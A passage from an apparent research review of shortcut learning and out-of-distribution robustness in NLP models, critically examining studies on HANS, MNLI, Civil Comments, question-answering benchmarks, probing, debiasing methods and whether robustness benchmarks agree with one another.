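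In question answering, the line bent upward, with OOD scores rising slowly at first and then quickly once SQuAD scores were already high. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn spurious correlations first and the task itself later. But they fitted their lines to untransformed scores, and a line that is straight on the probit scale bends in much the same way on ordinary axes. If the probit line has a slope of 1 and passes through the final scores of 93 on SQuAD and 51 on AdversarialQA, a model scoring 50 on SQuAD would score about 7 on AdversarialQA, and one scoring 80 would score about 27. The AdversarialQA score would then rise 20 points as the SQuAD score went from 50 to 80, and another 24 as it went from 80 to 93, without any change in what the model is learning.

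The third pattern, seen mainly in NLI, was V-shaped, with OOD accuracy falling and then rising. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap. In their account, mid-sized models get better at the distractor, while stronger ones learn to ignore it.

The example is weak evidence for this. Accuracy on ANLI stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. ANLI's test items are also ones that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong after training on MNLI and other data. A model that starts to resemble those two will make some of the same errors and fall below chance, even if word overlap isn't the cause.

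Civil Comments and AdvCivil fitted none of these patterns. The better a model did on Civil Comments, the worse it did on AdvCivil. A program made AdvCivil by altering comments until a model misclassified them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training made models rely more on spurious correlations that the alterations had removed. Part of the reason could again be that some models resembled the one attacked.

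### Tests that reward the shortcut

Accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy, is hard to reconcile with the view that shortcuts are a serious problem. If shortcuts raise in-distribution accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, improving one should often harm the other. Some researchers have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

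Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute accuracy on the line to flaws in the benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if models can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on its OOD test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

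Two simple models illustrate the argument. One uses only a shortcut that holds in 90% of the training items, and it is right exactly when the shortcut holds. The other uses only the content and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the shortcut holds.

| Share of test items where the shortcut holds | Shortcut model | Content model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (in distribution) | 90% | 80% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% |
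| 10% | 10% | 80% |

The second row is an OOD test because the proportions have changed. The shortcut model loses 5 points on it but still scores highest, so anyone choosing the model with the best OOD score would choose that one. Its reliance on the shortcut shows only in the last row.

More generally, let p be the share of training items where the shortcut holds, q the same share for test items, and c the accuracy of the content model. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders only if q < c < p. So q must be lower than the accuracy a model could reach without the shortcut, not just lower than p.

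Suppose a model combines the two models by using the shortcut on a random share s of items and the content on the rest. As s goes from 0 to 1, its in-distribution accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Its OOD accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on the first test and falls from 80% to 10% on the second. Plotting OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy therefore gives a straight line for each test, with a positive slope for the first (the pattern called "accuracy on the line") and a negative slope for the second.

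However, a rising line doesn't prove that a shift is harmless, because models also differ in ability. Suppose the shortcut holds in 90% of in-distribution items and 60% of out-of-distribution items. Model A ignores it and gets 70% right on both tests. Model B uses it on half of the items and gets 90% of the rest right by reading them, so it scores 90% in distribution and 75% out of distribution. B beats A on both tests, even though it would have scored 90% out of distribution without the shortcut. Whether accuracy on the line indicates a misspecified test therefore depends on which models the researchers compare.

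### The audit and Civil Comments

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also examined Civil Comments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text.

For a dataset like this, the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of items. In the test where the shortcut holds 85% of the time, the shortcut model has higher average accuracy than the content model, 85% compared with 80%. But it gets every item wrong where the shortcut fails, so its worst-group accuracy on the same items is 0%, compared with 80% for the content model.

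In a follow-up with the same first author, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden groups of this kind. They trained 710 text models, from BERT to GPT-2, on Civil Comments. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the full OOD set of 52,823 comments. They then used a program to search for a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. It found 25,000 comments, nearly half of the set, on which the correlation was about −0.3, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse.

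A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers checked the subsets on models that the search hadn't used. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The selected chest X-rays also more often showed certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

Wrong labels could produce the same result, though. A better model is more likely to give the right answer to a mislabelled comment, which then counts as an error. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result, that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the comments models misclassify most often show almost no correlation. That makes wrong labels less likely to be the whole explanation, but a much smaller set of debatable comments could still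 produce a correlation of −0.3 across all 25,000.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating the shift themselves. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* describes a version of Civil Comments in which comments that mention an identity tend to be toxic in the training data and harmless in the test data. A training method designed to ignore unstable correlations did better on this version than ordinary training. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues tried five special methods on BOSS and found little improvement, with only one helping on more than half of the datasets.

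This contrast is what one would expect if most natural tests don't punish shortcuts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives another possible reason, based on image data. Special methods work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, as colour does in recoloured digits. If the signal is subtle and spread over many features, they may fail even though it does harm. (Benchmarks built around known spurious correlations don't agree with one another either, as *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found for a group that includes MNLI and CivilComments.)

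### The shift that deployment brings

A misspecified test can still be the right one for choosing a model. If a shop's future reviews will resemble the test reviews, a model using a shortcut that holds 85% of the time will make fewer errors than a content model that is right 80% of the time. A test where the shortcut holds in only 10% of items would be a much worse predictor of how the models will perform for the shop. Koh and colleagues chose shifts for their relevance to applications, and by that standard it doesn't matter whether "accuracy on the line" holds.

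So the objection applies only to calling such a test evidence of robustness against shortcuts.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. At a hospital with similar records, the tube would still predict the diagnosis well. But untreated patients, who most need the model, don't have a tube.

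Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events that naturally disrupt correlations, such as a pandemic. Test data from such events would be realistic and would hurt the performance of models that rely on shortcuts. But these events are rare, and a benchmark can't cover changes that happen after it is built.

### A length cue in fake news

Some natural shifts do make a shortcut fail completely. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on an Urdu dataset called Ax-to-Grind. The dataset's fake news articles average 117 words and its real ones 35, because much of the real news consists of short dispatches. The model classified 92.9% of held-out articles correctly.

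Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, another Urdu dataset, where real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. The model called 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, for an accuracy of 50.1%. A model that had learned to label long articles as fake would do this. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind gave 77.3% accuracy, presumably because length didn't help in training, so the model had to learn something else.

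(The paper also reports a macro-F1 of 0.005, which can't be right, since giving one answer throughout a balanced test yields about 0.33. The figure matches the F1 for real articles alone.)

Length is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, in-distribution accuracy fell only slightly, to 92.2%. He concludes that the first 50 words also contain useful content. But the cut doesn't remove the length cue, because many real articles are still shorter than 50 words while many fake ones now have exactly 50. Shortening the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words would be a more direct check. If the model then classified most of them as real, length would be the cause.

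Models trained on either of two English fake news datasets scored at least 98.8% on their own dataset but about 50% on the other. Article length probably doesn't explain the drop for models trained on ISOT, one of the two, because its real and fake articles have similar lengths. All of ISOT's real articles come from the news agency Reuters, so a model can learn to recognise Reuters instead of judging whether a story is true. Even simple classifiers based on word counts scored 100% on ISOT. A large drop in scores between datasets shows that something the model learned doesn't carry over, but finding out what it was takes further analysis.

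The evidence on sarcasm is weaker still. A model trained on posts from debate forums scored 64.0% on a dataset of ironic tweets, only 4.5 points below a model trained on the tweets themselves. Haroon reports both that the model in the reverse test gave the same answer every time and that a technical error prevented the test from running. He predicts that the model would give a single answer because forum posts are longer than tweets. But ironic and ordinary tweets have the same average length, so training on them should not teach a model to associate length with sarcasm.

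## Retraining experiments and measurements inside models

Haroon could only suspect that article length had caused the Urdu fake news model's errors, because a low score can have many causes. To narrow them down, researchers change the training data, examine the model's internal workings or remove the suspected cue from individual inputs. They use these methods to test whether the training data led the model to fail and, separately, whether the trained model's answers depend on the cue.

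### Training briefly on the challenge set

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had failed a challenge set and trained them further on up to 1,000 items from it. They then tested the models on the rest of the challenge set and on the original test set. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably had too few examples of this kind.
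- Neither score changes. The model itself probably has a weakness that a little training can't fix.
- The score on the original test falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one has a different mix of labels or an artefact that the other lacks.

All three outcomes occurred. The table covers five of Naik and colleagues' NLI stress tests and the SQuAD passages to which Jia and Liang added distractors. BiDAF is a question answering network from that period.

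| Challenge set | Share of the gap closed | Score on the original test | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | over 90% (ESIM, 100 items) | stays high | training data |
| Spelling, length | little | unchanged | model |
| Numbers | all (ESIM, 100 items) | falls substantially | conflicting datasets |
| SQuAD with distractors | about 60% (BiDAF, 400 items) | falls by 7% | conflicting datasets |

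The negation result shows that ESIM could handle the items. It doesn't show that ESIM had stopped treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, because the network may have learned from a hundred items only to ignore the phrase that the test adds to every hypothesis. Testing the retrained network on other sentences containing "not" would help separate these explanations.

The numbers test is a clearer case of learning the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few examples, so they looked for simpler ways to pass. They found three rules that classify 82% of the 7,596 items correctly:

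1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

The second rule alone gives the right answer on 2,532 of the 2,664 items it covers. Retraining had therefore exposed a shortcut in the challenge set itself.

The second outcome is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than it seems. Misspellings vary so much that 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from. A version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better, so its word representations weren't the only problem. On the length test, ESIM had lost only 2.5 points to begin with, so retraining had little to recover.

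*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the third outcome for RoBERTa on inference from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered items improved accuracy on other altered items but lowered it on the original test sets.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models from the start on MNLI plus 30,000 items made from the same templates as HANS. The models then did very well on HANS, except for DA, which ignores word order and so can't solve many of the items. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, while DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. By the reasoning behind inoculation, BERT failed on HANS because MNLI lacks counterexamples, but DA's failure is also due to a weakness in the model itself.

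BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some of them left out. BERT did well on the omitted templates that begin with an adverb, where it had to distinguish words such as "certainly" and "probably". But when the researchers left out the entailed passives, it got none of those right. The training data still included passives that weren't entailed, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

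Training BERT on HANS-like items also improved its performance on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The improvement was large for short sentences but modest for long ones. HANS sentences are mostly short, so part of what BERT learned seems to depend on sentence length.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used retraining to test McCoy and colleagues' view that BERT represented the grammar but hadn't learned from MNLI to use it for inference. If that is right, training on a few examples of one construction should also help with others, whereas if BERT never learned the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction.

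"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" describes a program that swaps the subject and object of MNLI hypotheses, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Each original sentence served as a premise, paired with its swapped version as a hypothesis that doesn't follow from it. Adding 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI's training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap items from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

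The improvement extended to constructions that weren't in the new pairs. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on items with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", and from 33% to 83% on items with relative clauses. Randomly shuffling the words of MNLI items and giving them random labels had no benefit, so BERT needed examples that showed how word order affects meaning.

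BERT still did poorly on non-entailed passives, with only 13% accuracy after training with swapped pairs and 1% after training with passive sentences. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may lack the grammatical knowledge for passives, while for most of the other constructions it encoded the knowledge but didn't use it. The results on those other constructions are good evidence that unfamiliar grammar doesn't explain all of BERT's errors on HANS.

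Some of the 45-point gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often, since its accuracy on the entailed overlap items fell. The paper describes accuracy after training as similar on entailed and non-entailed items. If it was about 73% on each, BERT answered "entailment" on 73% of entailed items and 27% of non-entailed ones, a difference of 46 points. Before training, the difference was probably about 23 points, assuming BERT got 95% of the entailed items right, as in the original HANS experiment. By this measure, BERT's ability to tell the two kinds apart roughly doubled.

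### Removing counterexamples

Adding training examples shows what a model can learn, but not why some models did better on HANS without them. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the few counterexamples already in MNLI were responsible.

They counted 727 non-entailed MNLI items in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, perhaps because they matched words differently.) Pretrained models seemed to learn from such items. BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, and the larger version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing.

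To check this, the researchers sorted MNLI's non-entailed training items by word overlap and removed those with the most. As they removed more, accuracy on HANS fell. When 6.4% was gone, most of the pretrained models scored near chance. Removing the same number of items at random did not change their HANS accuracy.

The experiment removed 6.4% of MNLI's training set, or about 25,000 items, which is too many to support the claim, sometimes made, that a handful of counterexamples makes models robust. Most of these items must have had high rather than complete overlap. The random control doesn't quite match the main experiment, because it removes items with all three labels. The main experiment removes only non-entailed items, which raises the share of entailed items in the training data from about 33% to 36%. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the drop, but removing non-entailed items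 with low overlap would have been a better comparison.

The way models learn these items also supports the explanation. BERT's overall accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS and on held-out MNLI items with high overlap and no entailment kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers who stop training when overall MNLI accuracy stops improving will therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

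QQP has counterexamples too (247 pairs with the same words but different meanings), yet the pretrained models still scored only 36% to 43% on the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora. Tu and colleagues suspected that PAWS is harder to learn, so they trained models directly on 11,990 items from each challenge set. Accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on what it has to learn from them.

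These experiments require knowing the shortcut to find counterexamples to it. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, instead looked for training items that a model never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Many were counterexamples to known shortcuts. Training a second time on only these items substantially improved results on OOD tests for MNLI, QQP and a fact-checking dataset.

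### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can't change how often word overlap points to the wrong label in MNLI without also changing the sentences. They avoid this problem by designing their own data and planting a shortcut in it. They then know the true rule, control how often the shortcut gives a different answer, and can test a trained model on items where the two differ.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used this design to study how what a model learns is influenced by how easily each feature can be extracted from the pretrained model's internal representations and by how much evidence the training data provide against the shortcut, through items where it misleads. They found that the two factors together help predict which feature a model will use, both in artificial data and in English sentences.

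A theoretical idea shows why both should matter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study an idealised learner that always picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit all its training data. Suppose that describing the shortcut takes s bits, describing the true rule takes t bits, and listing one exception to the shortcut takes e bits. With k counterexamples, the learner can keep the shortcut and list the exceptions at a cost of s + ke. It switches to the true rule only when

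k > (t − s) / e

Identifying one item among MNLI's 392,702 takes about 19 bits, so listing the 128 counterexamples to word matching that a dropped "not" can't explain would take about 2,400 bits. The learner would use word order only if the rule for doing so took fewer than 2,400 extra bits to describe. Pretraining could shorten that description by supplying the grammar in advance, which would fit the results of Min and colleagues and Tu and colleagues. Real networks don't calculate description lengths, so the numbers are only an illustration.

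Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in nested arithmetic problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1). In the training problems, the answer to an inner step equaled the final answer. A model that saw all the written working could learn to copy the inner answer instead of completing the calculation, but a model that saw only the current step couldn't, because it couldn't see where the inner answer appeared in the full working.

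Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, then retrain the model, changing only how often the shortcut fails. If the model's behaviour changes, the training data caused the change. But this only shows what models do with the planted feature, which may be easier or harder to learn than the cues crowdworkers leave in real data.

### What a probe can recover

Probing looks for information inside a model. Researchers feed sentence pairs to the model and record the numbers it produces internally for each pair. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to predict a property of the pair, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it when choosing an answer.

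Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed models that researchers had trained to avoid shortcuts. The training methods rely on a second, weak model that mostly learns the shortcuts. In one method, the main model's loss on an item is

−(1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m

Here p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an item has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 0.64 if it gives only 20%. The main model therefore learns mostly from items where the shortcut doesn't help.

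Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily the probe could recover the shortcut by its compression:

C = L_unif / L_online

L_unif is the number of bits needed to transmit the property's values without the probe, which is one bit per item for a balanced yes-or-no property. L_online is the number needed with the probe, including the bits needed to train it. A higher C means the information is easier to recover.

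For BERT trained normally on MNLI, C was 3.2 for complete word overlap, and accuracy on the matching non-entailed HANS items was 38.9%. With the method above and a very small BERT as the weak model, accuracy rose to 75.3% and C rose to 4.8. Every debiased model trained on MNLI had a higher accuracy on these items and a higher C than ordinary BERT. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised C.

The paper concludes more generally that the better a method works on OOD tests, the more bias the model's representations contain. The evidence for this is weaker. The correlation between improvement and C was positive for six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with values from 0.29 to 0.76. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is significant on its own at the usual two-sided 5% level. For models trained on SNLI, two of the debiasing methods improved accuracy on HANS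 while lowering C.

Higher C need not be a bad sign, because a model may have to detect word overlap and weigh it against word order to avoid being misled by it. Joshi and colleagues' distinction also suggests this, since overlap is useful when combined with the rest of the sentence.

The study's baselines show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can recover from it. A probe detected complete overlap with 77.4% accuracy in a BERT that had never been trained on NLI, so BERT couldn't yet have been using overlap to judge entailment. Accuracy was 59.7% even in a network with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

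### Removing a pattern from the input

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to test use directly, without choosing the suspected shortcuts themselves. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One example is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.
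2. A program keeps patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. The program looks at items where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. It keeps the pattern if the model still chooses that label more often than on items without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites items to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new item without being told the original label.

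The measure of reliance is the change in the probability that the model gives to the pattern's usual label:

Δp = p(label | edited item) − p(label | original item)

The test counts a model as relying on a pattern if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. On MNLI, GPT-4o generated 625 candidate patterns, and ten remained after the statistical checks. BERT relied on nine of these and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap had the largest effects on BERT, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

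Ravuru and Srivastava point out that one edit often removes several patterns, so each effect is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. The choice of items may also exaggerate the effects. The edited items come from the training data, and their correct label is the one that usually accompanies the pattern. A model is likely to be especially confident about items it has trained on, so almost any rewrite might lower the probability it gives their correct label.

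Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The same edits had no clear effect on RoBERTa for three of the patterns that BERT relied on. Removing words such as "terrible" from film reviews changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. However, a long review contains many other clues to the verdict, so the film review result is less informative about NLI.

The one pattern that failed the test in both models, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, may have failed because there was too little data. Its average effect was −7.4 points, close to the figure for negation, but the test had only 27 edited items. The paper estimates that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size measured in BERT. That chance is too low to support the paper's conclusion that neither model uses the pattern.

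A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 NLI edits left the correct answer unchanged. The other five were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns in training. In one method, product of experts, a weak model sees only which patterns are present, and training combines its predictions with BERT's. BERT therefore gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. On HANS's non-entailed overlap items, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%. The overall HANS score implies that BERT still got about 95% of the entailed items right, so it hadn't simply stopped answering "entailment". (The paper gives a figure above 97%.)

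The size of this gain is very uncertain. The 54.3% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 6 to 84 points. Ordinary BERT's scores on these items also vary widely, from 9.5% here to 16% in the original HANS paper, 28% in Min and colleagues' experiments and 38.9% in Mendelson and Belinkov's. Comparing a debiased model from one paper with an ordinary BERT from another could therefore misstate the gain by 30 points.

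The two measures of reliance also rank the methods differently. Another method retrained BERT on groups of items in which each pattern was equally common with every label. It reduced the average Δp by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts, but raised accuracy on the same HANS items only to 27.2%. These figures also vary between runs, but they suggest that a model can become less sensitive to the edits without learning to solve the HANS items.

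A further experiment deleted the patterns from BERT's internal representations instead of from the text. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items rose to 50.2%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and to 72% on HANS's entailed items. The deletion clearly affected BERT's answers, an effect that a probe can't establish, but it also seems to have removed information that BERT needed for the task.

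### Which designs support a causal claim

Experiments that plant shortcuts give the firmest evidence on whether training data lead a model to adopt a shortcut, but only for artificial data. For MNLI, the best evidence comes from the experiment that compared removing high-overlap items with removing other items at random. Inoculation and added examples show that a model could have learned to pass, so the training data are a plausible cause of its failure, though there may be others.

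Testing whether a particular trained model uses a cue requires editing its inputs or representations, and the result is only as reliable as the edits. Removing training items and editing inputs both suggest that BERT uses word overlap as a shortcut. Neither method shows how many of BERT's errors on HANS the shortcut caused, and the remaining failures on passives suggest that it didn't cause all of them.

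## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

A model can do well on one test of word overlap and poorly on another, as GPT-4's results on HANS and PAWS showed. According to *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025), most studies use a single OOD test per task, so it matters how often the tests disagree.

Social scientists routinely check their tests for convergent validity, meaning that two tests said to measure the same property should give similar results. By this standard, two robustness benchmarks should rank models similarly, even if one is harder than the other. They agree, for example, if every model loses 30 points on one and 5 on the other but the models stay in the same order.

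A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that the two tests rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means the tests agree on three pairs out of four.

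Agreement can be high in question answering. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, compared 20 modelling approaches on 32 benchmarks. The approaches ranked similarly across the human-written benchmarks, even when the passages and questions were very different. But a strong model tends to beat a weak one on almost any test, so this agreement doesn't show whether the benchmarks measure robustness or just general ability.

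### Question answering scores and measured shortcuts

Štefánik and colleagues compared OOD scores with a separate measure of shortcut use. They took ten models fine-tuned on SQuAD, tested them on five other question answering datasets, and measured how much each relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation items into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. For the distance shortcut, the drop was 5.0% for a large version of the pretrained model ELECTRA and 11.6% for BERT.

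In the table, τ measures how closely a dataset's ranking of the ten models matches their ranking from least to most average shortcut use. The last column gives the average drop for a RoBERTa model trained on that dataset instead.

| Dataset | τ with low shortcut use | Drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
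| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Choosing a model by its score on SearchQA or Natural Questions would therefore be a worse way to avoid shortcuts than choosing by its ordinary SQuAD score. The differences among the top four datasets are too small to interpret. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the gap between TriviaQA and SQuAD is only two or three pairs of models. A random ordering would give a τ above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 5% of the time, so the values for SearchQA and Natural Questions are compatible with no relationship.

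All the datasets also have a weakness that the average doesn't show. The largest drops, of 10% to 17%, came from a shortcut based on answer length, and no dataset's ranking of models had a τ above 0.29 with a ranking by least reliance on that shortcut. For Natural Questions, τ was −0.47, so models that did better on that dataset tended to rely more on answer length.

It isn't entirely clear which dataset "AdversarialQA" is. The paper cites Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages, but the name usually refers to the questions from *Beat the AI*. The scores suggest it is *Beat the AI*, because the ten models got only 21% to 42% of the answers exactly right, which would be surprisingly low for Jia and Liang's passages. If so, a low score on questions written to fool a model is only slightly better evidence of shortcut use than a low score on SQuAD (0.76 compared with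 0.70).

Štefánik and colleagues take the last column of the table as evidence that the datasets share SQuAD's shortcuts. But they measured all the drops on SQuAD items, so a model trained on TriviaQA was working out of distribution. Items that a shortcut doesn't solve may also be harder in other ways, which would hurt such a model more. The column does show that a dataset can be useful for testing but bad for training, since TriviaQA has the highest τ and nearly the largest drop.

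A good correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice of model either. A large T5 model ranked first on NewsQA, although its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA. ELECTRA ranked first on SearchQA, even though SearchQA was poor at ranking the other models.

### Agreement at equal in-distribution accuracy

General ability could explain much of the agreement in that study. A stronger model probably scores higher on TriviaQA and also loses less accuracy when a shortcut doesn't apply, even if TriviaQA doesn't test for shortcuts.

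Boglioni and colleagues tried to remove this influence with partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together after accounting for a third. They calculated them in four steps:

1. Save the model at several points t during fine-tuning, and measure its in-distribution accuracy s_t and its accuracy s_t^d on each OOD test d.
2. For each OOD test, fit a curve f_d that predicts its score from the in-distribution score.
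3. Calculate how far each saved model is above or below the prediction: e_t^d = s_t^d − f_d(s_t).
4. Correlate these differences for two tests: ρ = corr(e^d1, e^d2).

Suppose a saved model gets 80% on MNLI, and the curves predict 60% on HANS and 65% on RTE. If it actually gets 64% on HANS and 63% on RTE, the differences are +4 and −2 points. If the saved models that beat the prediction on HANS usually fall short on RTE, ρ is negative, even if both scores rise during training. These differences resemble effective robustness (described with accuracy on the line), but they compare versions of one model instead of different models.

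The researchers fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They tested each model on whichever of those two datasets it wasn't trained on, and on WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. WNLI is a small GLUE dataset about what pronouns refer to, and SciTail comes from science exam questions. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50% in every case.

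| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Which model looks more robust depends on the test. OPT and OLMo2 had similar scores on SNLI, but OPT did much better on SciTail, and OLMo2 did much better on WNLI and PAWS.

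The partial correlations had no stable pattern. Two tests could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The correlations didn't get stronger in larger models, and it made little difference whether the training examples came from SNLI or MNLI. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several OOD tests when making claims about generalization.

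That advice is sensible, but the experiment probably makes the tests look more inconsistent than they are. All four OPT models scored between 46% and 53% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so much of the variation in those scores must be chance. Training on 128 examples is also unreliable. When trained on MNLI, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 61.2% on MNLI itself, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.1%. Neighbouring saved versions of a model are similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

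The tests also differ in what they measure. PAWS tests for paraphrase rather than entailment. Boglioni and colleagues also removed the neutral items, so models learned only to choose between entailment and contradiction. But HANS includes neutral pairs, which a model can't be expected to handle if it was trained without hypotheses that might or might not be true.

A partial correlation within one training run doesn't directly measure convergent validity. Two tests might rank finished models alike even if one model's scores on them move in opposite directions during training.

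### The same definition with different data

A clearer test of convergent validity would use benchmarks that share an explicit definition of what they measure. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) came close with tests of compositional generalization, the ability to interpret new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, one of its four datasets, a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into sequences of actions.

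Researchers usually test compositional generalization by dividing a dataset so that the test items differ from the training items in a particular way. For example, they may train a model on short items and test it on long ones, or test it on patterns that didn't occur in training. Sun and colleagues treat each way of dividing the data as a definition of compositional generalization. They ranked six modelling approaches, including BART and T5, on 18 divisions of four datasets.

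The average τ between two divisions was only 0.22, which means that they ranked about 61% of the pairs of models in the same order. Comparing a division with itself after retraining the models from different random starting points gave an average of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of divisions reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. With six models, unrelated rankings reach that level about 3% of the time, so chance could account for up to four of the ten.

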